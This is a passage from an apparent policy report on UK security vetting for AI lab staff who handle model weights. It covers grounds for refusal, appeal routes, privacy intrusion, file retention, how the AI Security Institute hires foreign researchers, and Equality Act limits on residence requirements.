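The Cabinet Office lists four grounds for refusing or withdrawing a clearance: links to people or activities that threaten national security, circumstances that leave someone open to pressure, dishonesty, and other signs of unreliability. A criminal record or an entry in MI5's files does not automatically disqualify someone, but lying about something minor can count against them more than the thing itself.

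Officials may award a clearance with aftercare instead of refusing it. They may then schedule an interim review, usually after 18 months to two years, that covers only the area of concern, according to the *SC* guidance pack for applicants. The number of people they refuse is secret. In Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026), Jarvis declined to say how many DV applicants had failed in 2025, because the figure might reveal where officials set the threshold.

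Applicants who fail vetting should be told why where possible. But officials may withhold the reasons to protect national security or someone else's confidentiality, and they have no general duty to explain a refusal to a new recruit. An applicant's options after a refusal depend on their employer.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | Employees of the deciding body and people who work for it under contract | Overturn the decision |
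| Security Vetting Appeals Panel | Employees and contractors' staff who have lost an internal appeal | Recommend that the department grant or restore the clearance |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Staff, contractors and recruits of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | Order a remedy |
| Employment tribunal | Anyone who alleges unlawful discrimination, including job applicants | Decide the discrimination claim |
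| Judicial review | Anyone, usually after trying the other routes | Quash the decision and send it back |

The person who hears an internal appeal must have had no part in the original decision. They can see everything the decision-maker saw and may ask for the intelligence behind any advice. Departments are barred from overruling UKSV pending the 2026 vetting review, so it is unclear how much an appeal can achieve.

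An applicant who loses has 28 days to tell the Security Vetting Appeals Panel in writing that she wants to appeal. A senior judge chairs the three-member panel. She can bring a friend to help present her case. If the case depends on secret evidence, the panel may, in exceptional circumstances, let her request a special advocate, a lawyer who can see material she can't. The panel only advises the head of the department, and does not award compensation or examine what her employer does next.

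The Cabinet Office's policy gives job applicants no right of appeal, but UK Security Vetting excludes only applicants who have no job offer, which suggests that someone with a conditional offer might be able to appeal internally. A lab could avoid this uncertainty by hiring the person first and applying for clearance afterwards.

If DSIT sponsored a weight custodian at a lab that did no government work, she might have no internal appeal, because she would be neither DSIT's employee nor a contractor's. Without an internal appeal, she could not reach the panel. Any sponsorship agreement should therefore give lab staff the right to appeal. If the NCSC were the sponsor, complaints might go instead to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ. That could suit the employee better, because the tribunal can order a remedy.

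A refusal does not end anyone's employment at a private lab. Alder could keep a refused engineer on its commercial products, and should do so if it can, because dismissing her over a decision that nobody will explain could lead to an unfair dismissal claim. The refusal may still affect her later, because UKSV and the sponsoring department can keep a record of it and share it with a future employer whose post requires vetting.

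### The cost to privacy

SC is fairly light for most people, but DV applicants must answer an interviewer's questions about their personal lives. The Cabinet Office's list of interview subjects includes drinking habits, though interviewers do not ask which political party the applicant supports.

UKSV may also ask applicants for three months of statements for every current account, credit card and store card, along with payslips, loan agreements, the latest mortgage statement and details of savings and investments. An engineer paid mostly in company shares would have a lot to explain, though wealth is not a security concern in itself.

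Vetting also intrudes on the privacy of people who have not applied for clearance. The financial review for DV covers assets and debts that the applicant holds jointly with a partner. Record checks can extend to the partner, recent former partners, both sets of parents and anyone who lives with the applicant. UKSV may also approach former employers and others the applicant didn't nominate. A researcher with parents in an authoritarian country could be seriously worried about giving the British government a list of relatives, whatever UKSV promises about confidentiality.

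The government normally keeps vetting information for 15 years after a clearance ends. If an engineer's SC ended when she left the lab in 2030, officials could hold her file until 2045. CTC holders, like those with SC or DV, must report major financial changes, according to UK Security Vetting's current form, *Change of Personal Circumstances*.

Vetting is voluntary, but people who decline cannot hold a post that requires it. That is reasonable for someone applying to an intelligence agency. It is harder on a researcher who joined a software company five years ago and now learns that her job needs DV. A lab that wants to vet existing staff should offer them an equivalent job without access to the weights, and accept that some good people will take that job or leave the company.

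### How the AI Security Institute hires foreign researchers

AISI competes with the labs for researchers and does not vet everyone it hires. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Staff in other roles must meet the civil service nationality requirements, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. AISI states in each job advert whether the post needs vetting.

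The advert that IT Jobs Watch reposted asked for SC, with at least two years of UK residence, and a willingness to undergo DV. Someone who had lived in the UK for three years could apply, but would be seven years short of the ten normally needed for DV. The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute outside government, was stricter. It required applicants for an AI security post it advertised in 2026 to be eligible for DV, which would exclude most people who had moved to the UK in the past decade.

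The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, approved exceptions to the normal recruitment rules so that AISI could compete for specialists, and has since used the same approach with other organisations (*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). The exceptions concern how AISI fills its posts and do not appear to relax vetting.

A lab could copy most of this. It could hire from anywhere, give new arrivals work that does not involve readable weights, and apply for SC once they had lived in the UK for two years. It would need a sponsor only for the SC application. Until then it could rely on its own checks, including a police certificate from the applicant's previous country, which employers may already request for BPSS.

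The arrangement would be harder for a lab than for AISI, because many of a lab's best researchers need to work with the weights from their first week. A leading researcher in Toronto might not accept two years of restricted access in London if a rival in California offered her full access immediately. She could do much of the same work without waiting if the lab set a strict data limit or required a second person's approval.

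The law also limits what a lab can do without a government requirement. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on nationality, so a lab that denied foreign nationals access to its weights would probably be breaking it. Requiring a period of UK residence would be easier to defend, but it would put foreign nationals at a disadvantage, so the lab would have to show that it was a proportionate way to protect the weights. It would be legally safer to restrict every new employee's access, whatever their nationality, until the lab had finished its checks.
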